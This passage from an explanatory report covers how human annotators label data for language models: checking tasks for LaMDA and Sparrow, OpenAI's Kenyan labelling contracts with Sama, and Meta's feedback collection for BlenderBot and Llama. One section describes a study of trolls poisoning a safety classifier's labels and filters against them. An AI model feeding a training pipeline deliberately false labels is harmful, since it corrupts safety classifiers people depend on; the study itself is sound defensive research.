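The number of judgements doesn't reliably show how long they take. For LaMDA, looking up the salt content of seawater and rewriting the reply could take longer than all 30 other judgements, most of which need only a quick reading. Sparrow's ten judgements are quick if the evidence is a few sentences long.

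OpenAI trained WebGPT's reward model only on the final choice, so at least 21 of the 22 judgements were left out of the training data. The researchers also tried training it to predict some of the others, but its accuracy didn't improve significantly. The extra steps may still have made annotators more careful. DeepMind benefited more from its detailed labels, because training Sparrow's preference model to predict which answers were supported improved the model.

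### The cost of preparing narrow questions

Asking workers narrow questions takes preparation. Sparrow's researchers consulted studies of harmful language and an in-house legal expert to write the rules, then wrote the practice tasks by hand. Google tested its safety task on ten people, who each labelled 25 conversations, and had four specialists label another 100 so that it could check workers' labels against theirs. OpenAI made a video and a detailed instruction document for its workers.

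Most of this preparation is done only once, so it matters less in a large project. If it takes F hours and a narrow question saves s minutes per item, the time saved equals the preparation time after 60F/s items. With invented values of 200 hours and one minute, that is 12,000 items, slightly fewer than Sparrow's probing conversations. A small project would spend more time on preparation than it saved.

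Separate labels would also let DeepMind change the weight of each rule without buying new labels, for example if it later decided that medical advice mattered more than repetition. Thoppilan and colleagues had combined their safety labels into one score, and called this a key limitation because it left little room to weigh the objectives differently.

### Checking stronger models

As models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to spot. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators often skimmed fluent answers and had trouble noticing contradictions and subtle bias. They gave mostly positive scores even when the answers were biased, contradictory or out of date.

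In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people check facts. They recruited 475 people through Prolific to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, using online research. The raters checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of five or six people raised this to 80.6%. If five people each had a 75% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. The raters therefore evidently tended to fail on the same sentences, so hiring more of them would have helped little.

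An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Human raters were right on 71.3% of those sentences. Using the raters' verdicts for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters also saw the evidence the AI had found. At the unassisted raters' pace, checking 280 sentences takes about 60 hours, compared with 420 hours for the full set. When raters also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The raters improved with practice, until even the evidence alone no longer helped them.

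Experts also struggle when they work alone. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. They hid claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the errors.

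The specialists did much better as auditors. When an AI checker's verdict differed from the recorded one, the checker had to supply evidence, and the specialist decided which verdict was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The specialists relied on the checkers to flag disputes, so an error that both missed would have stayed in the data. Huang and colleagues say it would be impractical to have several specialists check everything independently, because few people know each subject well enough, a single claim can take hours to verify, and one report may contain hundreds.

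## Safety labels from Kenya: OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The annotators for LaMDA and Sparrow looked for faults in a chatbot's own replies. OpenAI wanted a separate program that could recognise harmful text in training data, customers' requests and a model's answers. To train it, OpenAI needed people to read and label a great deal of such text. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, bestiality, torture, suicide or murder in graphic detail.

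The main account of this work is an investigation by Perrigo for *TIME*, which drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. Sama's workers labelled text to train a detector that could screen the chatbot's training data and its output. People often confuse them with InstructGPT's contractors, who wrote and ranked answers to train the chatbot itself.

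### Three contracts

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labels on descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. At that rate $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for 36 people.

The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Most were "agents", the most junior grade, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. An agent who hit every target for speed and accuracy could earn $1.44 an hour after tax. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could earn up to $2. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the top rates. By Perrigo's figures, workers would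 have taken home $21,000 to $32,000 of the $200,000.

OpenAI never paid the full amount, because Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last labels in March. OpenAI said the contracts were worth "about $150,000 over the course of the ...", which would cover 12,000 hours.

### Seventy passages a shift, or 250

Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70. A shift cost OpenAI $112.50, so the two accounts imply very different prices for a label. The table assumes that workers spent the whole shift labelling.

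| | Workers, low figure | Workers, high figure | Sama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per shift | 150 | 250 | 70 |
| Minutes per passage | 3.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Cost to OpenAI per passage | $0.75 | $0.45 | $1.61 |
| Passages for $200,000 | 267,000 | 444,000 | 124,000 |

Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker labelling 250 a shift had about 2.2 minutes for each, enough to read about 520 words at 240 words a minute, with no time left to choose a label. That pace was possible only if most passages were short. If the average was 300 words, a worker labelling 250 passages read 75,000 words a day, about the length of a novel, and one labelling 70, Sama's figure, read 21,000.

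Perrigo's description of "tens of thousands" of passages fits Sama's account a little better. At $1.61 each, $150,000 would buy about 93,000 labels, while at 75 cents it would buy 200,000. But several people may have read each passage, and some paid hours may have gone into training, so the total doesn't settle the dispute. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, one of the workers, Mophat Okinyi, later recalled viewing up to 700 passages a day, which leaves 46 seconds for each.

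### What the labels were for

OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's detector. The paper explains what the detector's labels had to achieve, but it doesn't name the vendors, so it isn't clear how many of the labels came from Nairobi.

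Annotators sorted text into five broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three had grades of severity. Sexual content, for example, ranged from acceptable medical or educational material, through erotica and descriptions of illegal acts, to anything involving minors. The grades reduced disagreement between annotators, as specific rules did for Sparrow.

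To keep the labels consistent, OpenAI held regular sessions to review borderline cases, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. In one such case in March 2022, a Sama worker asked OpenAI whether to label a story as sexual violence. In the story, a character is raped but later seems to take part willingly. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply.

OpenAI also had to audit the labels, and simple accuracy was a poor measure. Only 0.04% of a sample of users' prompts involved self-harm, so an annotator who marked every prompt as safe would be right 99.96% of the time on that category. For each category, auditors instead checked ten texts that annotators had labelled as harmful and ten that the model considered probably harmful. They combined the results into a score called F1,

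F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the annotator's harmful labels that were correct and R is the share of harmful texts that the annotator caught. The annotator who marks everything as safe has an R of zero and so scores zero.

Harmful text was also expensive to find because it was rare. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. The model scored a large random batch of customers' text, and the system picked some texts at random, some with high scores for harm, and some with scores near 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty. Annotators labelled these texts, and OpenAI retrained the model on them, then repeated the process. Markov and colleagues compared this method with random selection over three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000.

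| Label | Share of randomly selected texts | Share selected by active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | About 40% |

Finding 1,000 harmful texts would take about 29,000 readings with random selection but only 2,500 with active learning. At 75 cents a reading, the cost falls from about $22,000 to $1,900. Annotators read the same 1,000 harmful texts under either method, but active learning removes most of the harmless ones in between, so a shift of 150 passages would contain about 60 harmful ones instead of five. Sama's teams may have faced a similar concentration, since each had a single subject and much of the text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet. Perrigo doesn't report how OpenAI chose the text.

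Public datasets had few examples of self-harm or extreme violence, so instead of relying only on searching for them, OpenAI had GPT-3 write some to help train the first version of the detector. But the detector got worse when the researchers added twice as much machine-labelled synthetic text as they had human-labelled text.

Real text with human labels was much more useful. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from customers raised the detector's score for self-harm from 0.09 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well it finds harmful text without raising false alarms. At the prices in the first table, that many labels would cost between $27,000 and $96,000. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI hadn't rigorously tested the detector in those languages. Markov and colleagues explained that most customers wrote in English.

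Researchers at Peking University gave annotators more freedom in *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that people would apply the labels differently, because they wanted to study human preferences rather than enforce a company's policy. Full-time workers judged 57,333 AI-generated videos, each together with the request behind it, against 12 kinds of harm. A separate quality-control department reviewed the work, and the researchers spot-checked 20% of it. About 24% of the videos received at least one harm label. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed closely with the workers on those labels, but not on which of two videos was better.

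### The image pilot and the cancellation

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a different OpenAI project, which Perrigo says was apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. Sama collected sexual and violent images, some illegal under American law. It delivered 1,400 images and charged $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some under "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Others showed rape, bestiality or graphic deaths.

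Sama said its agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering illegal categories only after work had begun. Sama's staff in East Africa complained to executives, who stopped the pilot and gave notice that the company would end all its projects for OpenAI. Sama also dismissed employees who had failed to vet the request properly.

OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 images and had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt to collect them. It also said it hadn't opened the files, so it couldn't confirm whether any of the images were C4. The two statements agree that Sama shouldn't have collected such images, but they don't explain how the instructions came to include them.

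Four employees said managers gave them a different reason for the cancellation, a *TIME* investigation into Sama's work for Facebook, where moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse. Three days after the investigation appeared on 14 February, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing supports the employees' account, but the pilot took place in the same month, so both the pilot and the investigation could have contributed.

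Most of the three dozen workers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers explained that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such material, "we replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

### Psychological harm and counselling

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality committed in front of a child. Okinyi said he began avoiding people and imagining threats from those around him. His pregnant wife told him he had changed, and she left him. These accounts can't show how many other workers suffered or how badly, but they are consistent with one another and with the material the workers had to read.

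The workers and Sama also disagree about counselling. The four interviewees said the sessions were unhelpful, and were rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Both accounts could be partly true, since a worker with a target of 250 passages may not feel free to take time for counselling.

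OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama limited exposure to explicit text and let workers opt out without penalty. Markov and colleagues likewise write that counsellors vetted annotators beforehand and that annotators knew the risks and could withdraw. But the bonus for explicit material made up nearly 30% of a Sama agent's combined salary and bonus. Agents who asked for other work would probably have lost that bonus, as those whom Sama reassigned after the cancellation did. Anthropic's red-teamers, by contrast, could choose topics they could tolerate.

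One argument for the work, despite these harms, is that a trained detector can screen text that human moderators would otherwise have to read. Markov and colleagues thank data workers for helping to make moderation "less demanding of human labor". But this benefit goes mostly to people other than the labellers. It is a reason to have someone label the text, but it doesn't determine how many passages one person should read or what care they should get.

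### The price and the local wage

The workers took home between 11% and 16% of what OpenAI paid Sama. For the hate-speech labelling of TikTok comments, where wages and hours are public, the client paid about $16 an hour, of which the workers on Prolific received about $12.

Sama provided much more than a marketplace does. It said the $12.50 also covered its premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, while Prolific's clients do their own checking. The Kenyan wages are after-tax figures, which makes the gap look wider. Even so, Sama's account doesn't show how much of the rest went on each cost and how much was profit.

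Sama defended its wages mainly by saying they were good by local standards. In a statement quoted by Condia, the company said it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month ($210 to $323), more than twice Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, had argued that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets". Many workers had poor alternatives. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about three quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum with 50% unemployment.

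Perrigo and Sama roughly agree on monthly pay. An agent's $170 salary and $70 bonus total $240, which is within Sama's range. They disagree mainly about what to compare that pay with, because Kenya has no universal minimum wage. Perrigo used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, which is slightly more than agents took home.

Sama also claimed that its pay was comparable to an American wage of $30 to $45 an hour. Its monthly pay range works out at about $1.30 to $2 an hour for a 160-hour month, so the claimed equivalent is about 22 times the actual wage. American prices are nowhere near 22 times Kenyan prices. Sama may have meant that its workers ranked as high among local earners as someone on $30 an hour would among Americans, which is a much weaker claim about what the wage can buy.

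Later evidence supports Sama on the minimum wage but not on the living wage. Fairwork (2025), a research project at Oxford University that scores employers, found that Sama paid more than the legal minimum, reliably and on time. In August 2025 the company raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. But Sama's living-wage calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants, and workers described living "hand to mouth" and borrowing money.

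Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama refused access to its sites and a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found 32 workers to interview through unions, researchers and social media. By then Sama had left content moderation, so the findings concern other annotation work. Workers said that compulsory activities, including wellness sessions, could fall outside paid hours, which suggests another reason why counselling can fail. Sama changed its overtime policy after Fairwork raised the problem.

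Local wage levels explain why people took the job, and the workers' dismay at losing it shows that the income mattered to them. But low local wages don't show that OpenAI's contracts couldn't have paid for more. Doubling an agent's take-home pay would have added about $1.32 an hour before tax, or 11% of the hourly contract price. A raise for three dozen people could hardly have distorted a large city's labour market, although Sama's other staff might have demanded the same rate.

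### A union, a petition and the courts

In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed what the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. Richard Mathenge, who had worked on the OpenAI contracts, was among them.

Two months later, Mathenge, Okinyi and two colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama and other outsourcing companies. They said that their temporary contracts hadn't adequately described the job and that they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and insomnia (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). They also said they had received no psychological support, a stronger claim than Perrigo's interviewees made. They asked for laws to protect outsourced workers and to recognise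 harmful content as a workplace hazard.

OpenAI acknowledged that the work was "challenging" and said that people should do it "humanely and willingly", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. The company said it had its own wellness standards for annotators but didn't answer the specific claims about illness and support.

The main court cases concern Facebook moderation rather than the OpenAI contracts. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) recounts that Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions, and that another 43 moderators brought a second case. Motaung's suit alleges that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour, which Sama denies. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators. According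 to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, judges rejected Meta's objections in February and April 2023, and in September 2024, 185 moderators won the right to take their case over mass dismissals to trial.

These rulings decided where the moderators could sue but did not decide whether Meta had to compensate them. The rulings could still matter to OpenAI's annotators, because OpenAI also says that its contractor was responsible for the annotators' pay and care. More claims have followed, including one by 30 former Meta moderators for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

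Kenya's government has reasons to side with the companies. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT services, and Atieno and colleagues report that a contractor for Meta raised its legal trouble with him. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, a commentary on a separate case, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side. According to Fairwork, parliament was considering a bill in late 2025 that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour and human rights violations. Thirty-five tech workers had challenged it in court.

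The fear of losing jobs has some basis. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after a contract with Meta ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

The moderators' dispute with Meta was still going on in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing. The petitioners who labelled text for OpenAI had asked for similar investigations and rules more than three years earlier.

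## Meta from BlenderBot 3 to Llama 3: corrections, then comparisons in bulk

Meta, which the Kenyan moderators took to court, was also buying data to train its own chatbots, and it tried three approaches between 2022 and 2024. For BlenderBot 3, it paid people to explain and repair a chatbot's mistakes. For Llama 2, it bought more than a million comparisons. For Llama 3, annotators picked the better answer and sometimes improved it.

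### From a thumbs-down to a rewritten answer

BlenderBot 3 could search the web before replying, so it could fail by using a poor search query, overlooking the useful part of a page, or writing a bad reply from good material. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to talk to earlier Meta chatbots. They collected several kinds of feedback on every message to see which improved the chatbots most.

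First, 152 people proposed 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers then picked a task and asked a chatbot for help with it. If a worker asked which gravel suits a steep driveway and the chatbot described the history of gravel roads, the worker would mark the reply as bad, write a complaint, which might be "I asked about steep driveways", and choose where the fault lay. If the chatbot had searched for the wrong thing, the worker typed a better query. If it had ignored a useful search result, the worker selected the relevant passage. For any other fault, the worker wrote the reply the chatbot should have given.

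The chatbot used these repairs immediately, for example by searching again with the worker's query, so a bad reply didn't end the conversation. The dataset, FITS, covers about 105,000 chatbot messages. Workers found fault with 43% of them and supplied about 13,000 search queries, 17,000 passages and 16,000 rewritten replies.

Xu and colleagues trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on the first round of this data and measured how often each gave a good reply in new conversations with workers. Unlike BlenderBot 2, SeeKeR writes down the relevant fact before it composes a reply.

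| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good-or-bad marks | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Rewritten replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Fixes to individual steps, such as search queries | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Marks and fixes together | 47.0% | 59.1% |

More effort from workers didn't always produce a better chatbot. SeeKeR learned more from simple marks than from rewritten replies, and both chatbots learned least from complaints. A complaint identifies what is wrong with a reply but doesn't show what a good one would look like. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), researchers tried to get more out of complaints by training a second model to turn them into good replies. They kept the marks and rewritten replies for only 20% of the training messages, about 7,700.

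The results for marks depend heavily on the algorithm. The best one, DIRECTOR, estimates how likely each possible next token is and whether it belongs in the kind of reply that workers liked. BlenderBot 2 reached only 36.1% with a more ordinary method, in which a reward model picks the best of several finished replies.

The 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 gave good replies 64.8% of the time after training that included these corrections. OPT-175B, the model Meta built it from, did so 43.0% of the time when given a few worked examples. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on many other sets of conversations, so the corrections can't account for the whole difference. Still, workers had written them while talking to much smaller models, and Xu and colleagues concluded that such data remains useful as models grow.

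### Feedback from the public

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that collecting data from paid workers doesn't scale indefinitely and that the data may not reflect what real users want. Meta therefore put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each message. After a thumbs-down, users could choose from five reasons, such as "Off Topic / Ignoring Me", and the chatbot might ask what it should have done better.

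In early data from two versions of the chatbot, users rated only about 7% of 24,285 messages. About 750 of these roughly 1,600 ratings were thumbs-down. Xu and colleagues had warned that requests for detailed feedback might put real users off altogether.

The ratings were also unreliable. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample agreed with 79% of users' dislikes but only 70% of their likes. Three workers reviewed each message, and a single dislike among them counted as a dislike, which made agreement on dislikes more likely. The crowdworkers also judged 31% of users' own messages to be bad, and 42% of those, or about one user message in eight, to be rude or inappropriate.

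In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how much damage hostile users could do. They trained a small classifier on 200 labelled examples to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. With honest labels, its error rate was 4%. They then simulated a group in which half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. This made about 40% of all labels wrong and raised the error rate to 31%.

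Their best remedy relied on trolls misbehaving repeatedly. They trained a model on part of the data, had it predict the labels for the rest, and discarded everyone who disagreed with it too often. Among the remaining users, they discarded only the individual labels that disagreed. This cut the error rate to 12%, but only 54% of the discarded examples came from trolls, so the filter also removed a lot of honest users' work. It raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls wrote only subtle abuse and marked it as safe. To test such filters on real conversations from the website, the researchers again had to pay crowdworkers, three for each of 527 messages.

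### Why Llama 2 stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

For Llama 2, a family of models released in 2023, Meta used no data from its own users and went to outside vendors instead. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the researchers began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, but found that much of the data available from third parties lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. Results improved notably when they set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand demonstrations from the vendors.

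Annotators wrote both the request and the answer. One annotator asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, then wrote a line for each. Data from different vendors led to markedly different models.

Meta stopped buying demonstrations after collecting 27,540. Its researchers had compared 180 handwritten answers with answers from the model trained on such data and found the model's "often competitive" with the annotators', so they decided to put more of their annotation effort into comparisons. A check of 180 examples, less than 1% of the total, is slim evidence for such a large decision, and "often competitive" isn't a measured rate. But the check does show that many further demonstrations would have been no better than what the model could already write.

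Many of the researchers had at first preferred demonstrations, because a written answer provides more information than a choice between answers. They changed their minds partly because reinforcement learning proved cheap and quick. They also noticed that annotators' writing varied a lot, and a model that imitates all of it learns the bad answers along with the good. Even perfect imitation would only match the best writers. An annotator can recognise a better poem than they could write, so comparisons can train the model to write better than its annotators.

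Meta didn't test what the same hours spent writing demonstrations would have achieved, a test Wu and colleagues had run for book summaries. It still used some demonstrations. To teach Llama 2 about time, it collected 1,000 examples tied to particular dates, such as a question about how long ago Barack Obama became president.

### A quarter of a million comparisons in a week

For each comparison, the annotator wrote a message and chose between two answers from different versions of the model. Meta used single pairs, rather than longer rankings like OpenAI's, because it wanted as many different requests as possible.

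The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. In this selection, an example means the conversation so far plus one of the two answers.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 | 234 |

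Meta collected more than half of the comparisons in the last four weeks, as it took on more annotators and the existing ones got faster. The total is about eight and a half times the size of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and the examples are more than three times as long. Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including Anthropic's. It had used these public datasets to start training reward models before its own data arrived.

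The weekly schedule kept the reward models up to date, as Anthropic's had. But as the chatbots improved, annotators marked a much larger share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure", which made their work less productive. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time for these near-ties.

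Meta tried to use the strength of each preference in training. It subtracted a margin m from the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one (a − b in the usual formula), so the error for each pair became

−log [1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b − m)))].

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie, so the reward model had to score clear winners further above the responses they beat. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%, or to 63.0% with smaller margins. The gain is small, but annotators need very little time to record how strong a preference is.

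For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote requests designed to provoke bad answers. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of these comparisons, so the annotator could only choose the less harmful one. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed people would prefer the safer answer.

Llama 2's reward models were still improving when collection ended, after 1.4 million comparisons. This fits the argument by Chaudhari and colleagues that training an accurate reward model takes an impractically large amount of feedback.

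### Estimating the bill

An outside price gives a rough idea of what the comparisons cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study by Google researchers, puts a human comparison of two summaries at $0.67. The researchers took the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, $0.11 per 50 words, and applied it to the average length of a post and its two summaries:

304 words ÷ 50 × $0.11 = $0.67.

They left out the cost of training annotators and any extra pay for experts.

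The two answers in each Llama 2 comparison averaged 468 tokens in total, or about 350 words at three quarters of a word per token. At the same price per word, a comparison would cost $0.77 and the whole collection about $1.1 million. If the client also paid for the annotator to read the earlier conversation, each comparison would involve about 775 words and cost $1.70, bringing the total to $2.4 million.

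The lower figure is probably too low. At an illustrative $20 an hour, $0.77 pays for 2.3 minutes of work. Reading 350 words takes about a minute and a half, which leaves less than a minute to write a message, choose an answer and rate the preference. If each comparison had taken the ten minutes that WebGPT's annotators spent checking sources, the labour would have come to 236,000 hours and $4.7 million. None of these totals includes the vendors' overheads.

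Meta found comparisons attractive because the model kept improving as the company bought more of them, not because they saved money. If a demonstration took a quarter of an hour at the same $20 an hour, all 27,540 would have cost about $138,000, a fraction of even the lowest estimate for the comparisons.

### Llama 3: choose an answer, then repair it

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta kept the comparison task for Llama 3, but that after choosing the better answer, an annotator could also edit it or tell the model how to improve it. Some of the data therefore ranks three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Anthropic had used edited replies in much the same way in 2022, but only for a small part of its data.

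The answer about the barking dog recommends keeping a diary but includes a false sentence about the police. The annotator prefers it to an answer that only explains why dogs bark, then deletes the false sentence. This produces three preference pairs: edited over chosen, edited over rejected, and chosen over rejected.

The edit adds information to an ordinary comparison, but the order doesn't, because the edited answer always comes first. The edited and chosen answers differ by one sentence, so a reward model can learn that the sentence was the problem. Comparing the chosen answer with the rejected one doesn't show whether the annotator cared about the diary, the tone or the length.

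Meta trained only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". It discarded pairs whose answers were too similar, though it still had to pay annotators to read them.

### HelpSteer3: one group comments, another edits

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public collection of corrections from the chipmaker NVIDIA. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries worked on it through two vendors, Translated and Scale AI. Meta invested in Scale AI later that year. Annotators on scientific and coding tasks needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience as a software engineer. Translated paid its active annotators at least their local minimum wage, while Scale AI set pay according to the project, the skills required and local living costs.

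Three to five annotators read each answer and wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful it was. NVIDIA kept the three comments that agreed most, which gives about 245,000 comments on 81,642 answers. The comments averaged 438 characters, or roughly 70 words. A separate group of editors then revised answers to follow the comments, producing 14,461 edited answers for training. Each edited answer required at least four people, whereas most of InstructGPT's rankings required only one annotator each.

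NVIDIA limited the cost by choosing which answers to edit. It left out those that most annotators had called perfect, because they needed no fixing, and those most had called unhelpful, because an editor would have to start again. It also skipped requests for answers of more than 2,000 words, because its contracts with the vendors didn't cover the extra effort. So the data has no corrections to very long answers, which are among the hardest for a user to check.

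Editors needed supervision too, because early on many ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. These bad edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that editors found deleting easier than writing. NVIDIA had the work redone, then used 3,274 pairs of bad and good edits to train a reward model. Llama 3's ordering depends on the edited answer being better, which NVIDIA's experience shows isn't safe to assume without checks.

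The researchers used the data to train two models, one to criticise an answer and one to revise it. These models raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, an automatic test made up of difficult requests. NVIDIA's own, stronger version of Llama 3.1 rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. The researchers raised that score to 92.7 by generating many drafts and comments for each request and keeping the best result.

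People saw a smaller difference. On 44 requests, they preferred this larger system's answers 16 times and the original model's 7 times, and rated the two about the same on the other 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

The written comments seem to matter most for difficult requests. NVIDIA's editing model scored 84.5 on Arena Hard when trained without comments and 86.4 when trained the same way with them. On a test with easier requests, the version without comments did better. The gap on Arena Hard is small relative to the margins of error, so this evidence is only suggestive.

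Edits also have a weakness as demonstrations because human editors leave most of an answer alone, so a model that imitates them can do well in training by copying. NVIDIA's editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults, until reinforcement learning fixed this.

### When a correction is worth the extra minutes

Suppose reading and choosing takes c minutes, editing takes another e, and a share u of ordinary comparisons is clear enough to use. For the time that one corrected item takes, a project could buy

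u × (1 + e/c)

usable comparisons. The correction is the better purchase if it improves the model by more than that many comparisons would.

As an invented example, if choosing the better answer takes two minutes, editing it takes another six and no pairs are discarded, a correction has to be as useful as four comparisons to justify the time. If choosing takes seven minutes because the answers are long, the correction only has to be as useful as 1.9 comparisons. If half the pairs are also too close to use, it has to be as useful as slightly less than one. Corrections are therefore most attractive when the answers take a long time to read and differ little in quality, as they increasingly did for Llama 2.

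Lighter kinds of correction can take even less time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked. The researchers made an additional training pair from each disliked passage, so a pair of answers yielded 10.4 training pairs on average instead of one. These training pairs all come from one person reading one request, so they can't be worth ten independent comparisons, but together they only need to be worth 1.09 comparisons to justify the extra 36 seconds.

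There is little direct evidence on how much a full rewrite is worth. The first round of FITS training data had 6,601 rewritten replies and 38,523 good-or-bad marks. Dividing each improvement by the number of items used makes a rewritten reply worth about nine marks for BlenderBot 2 and fewer than three for SeeKeR. This estimate is crude, because improvements don't grow in proportion to the data and the training methods differed. But it suggests that if a rewrite takes ten times as long as a mark, collecting marks could be a better use of annotators' time, especially for SeeKeR, the better chatbot.

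A correction also depends on the annotator knowing more than the model about the part they change. Someone who couldn't write a better answer than Llama 2 might still spot and remove a false sentence in its answer, so corrections can remain useful after demonstrations stop helping. But annotators can misjudge which sentences are false. The Prolific workers who checked Gemini's sentences misjudged a quarter of them, even with online research. If an annotator deletes a true sentence by mistake, the reward model learns to prefer the answer without it.

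## OpenAssistant, Dolly, LIMA and PRISM: data made without a large laboratory's budget

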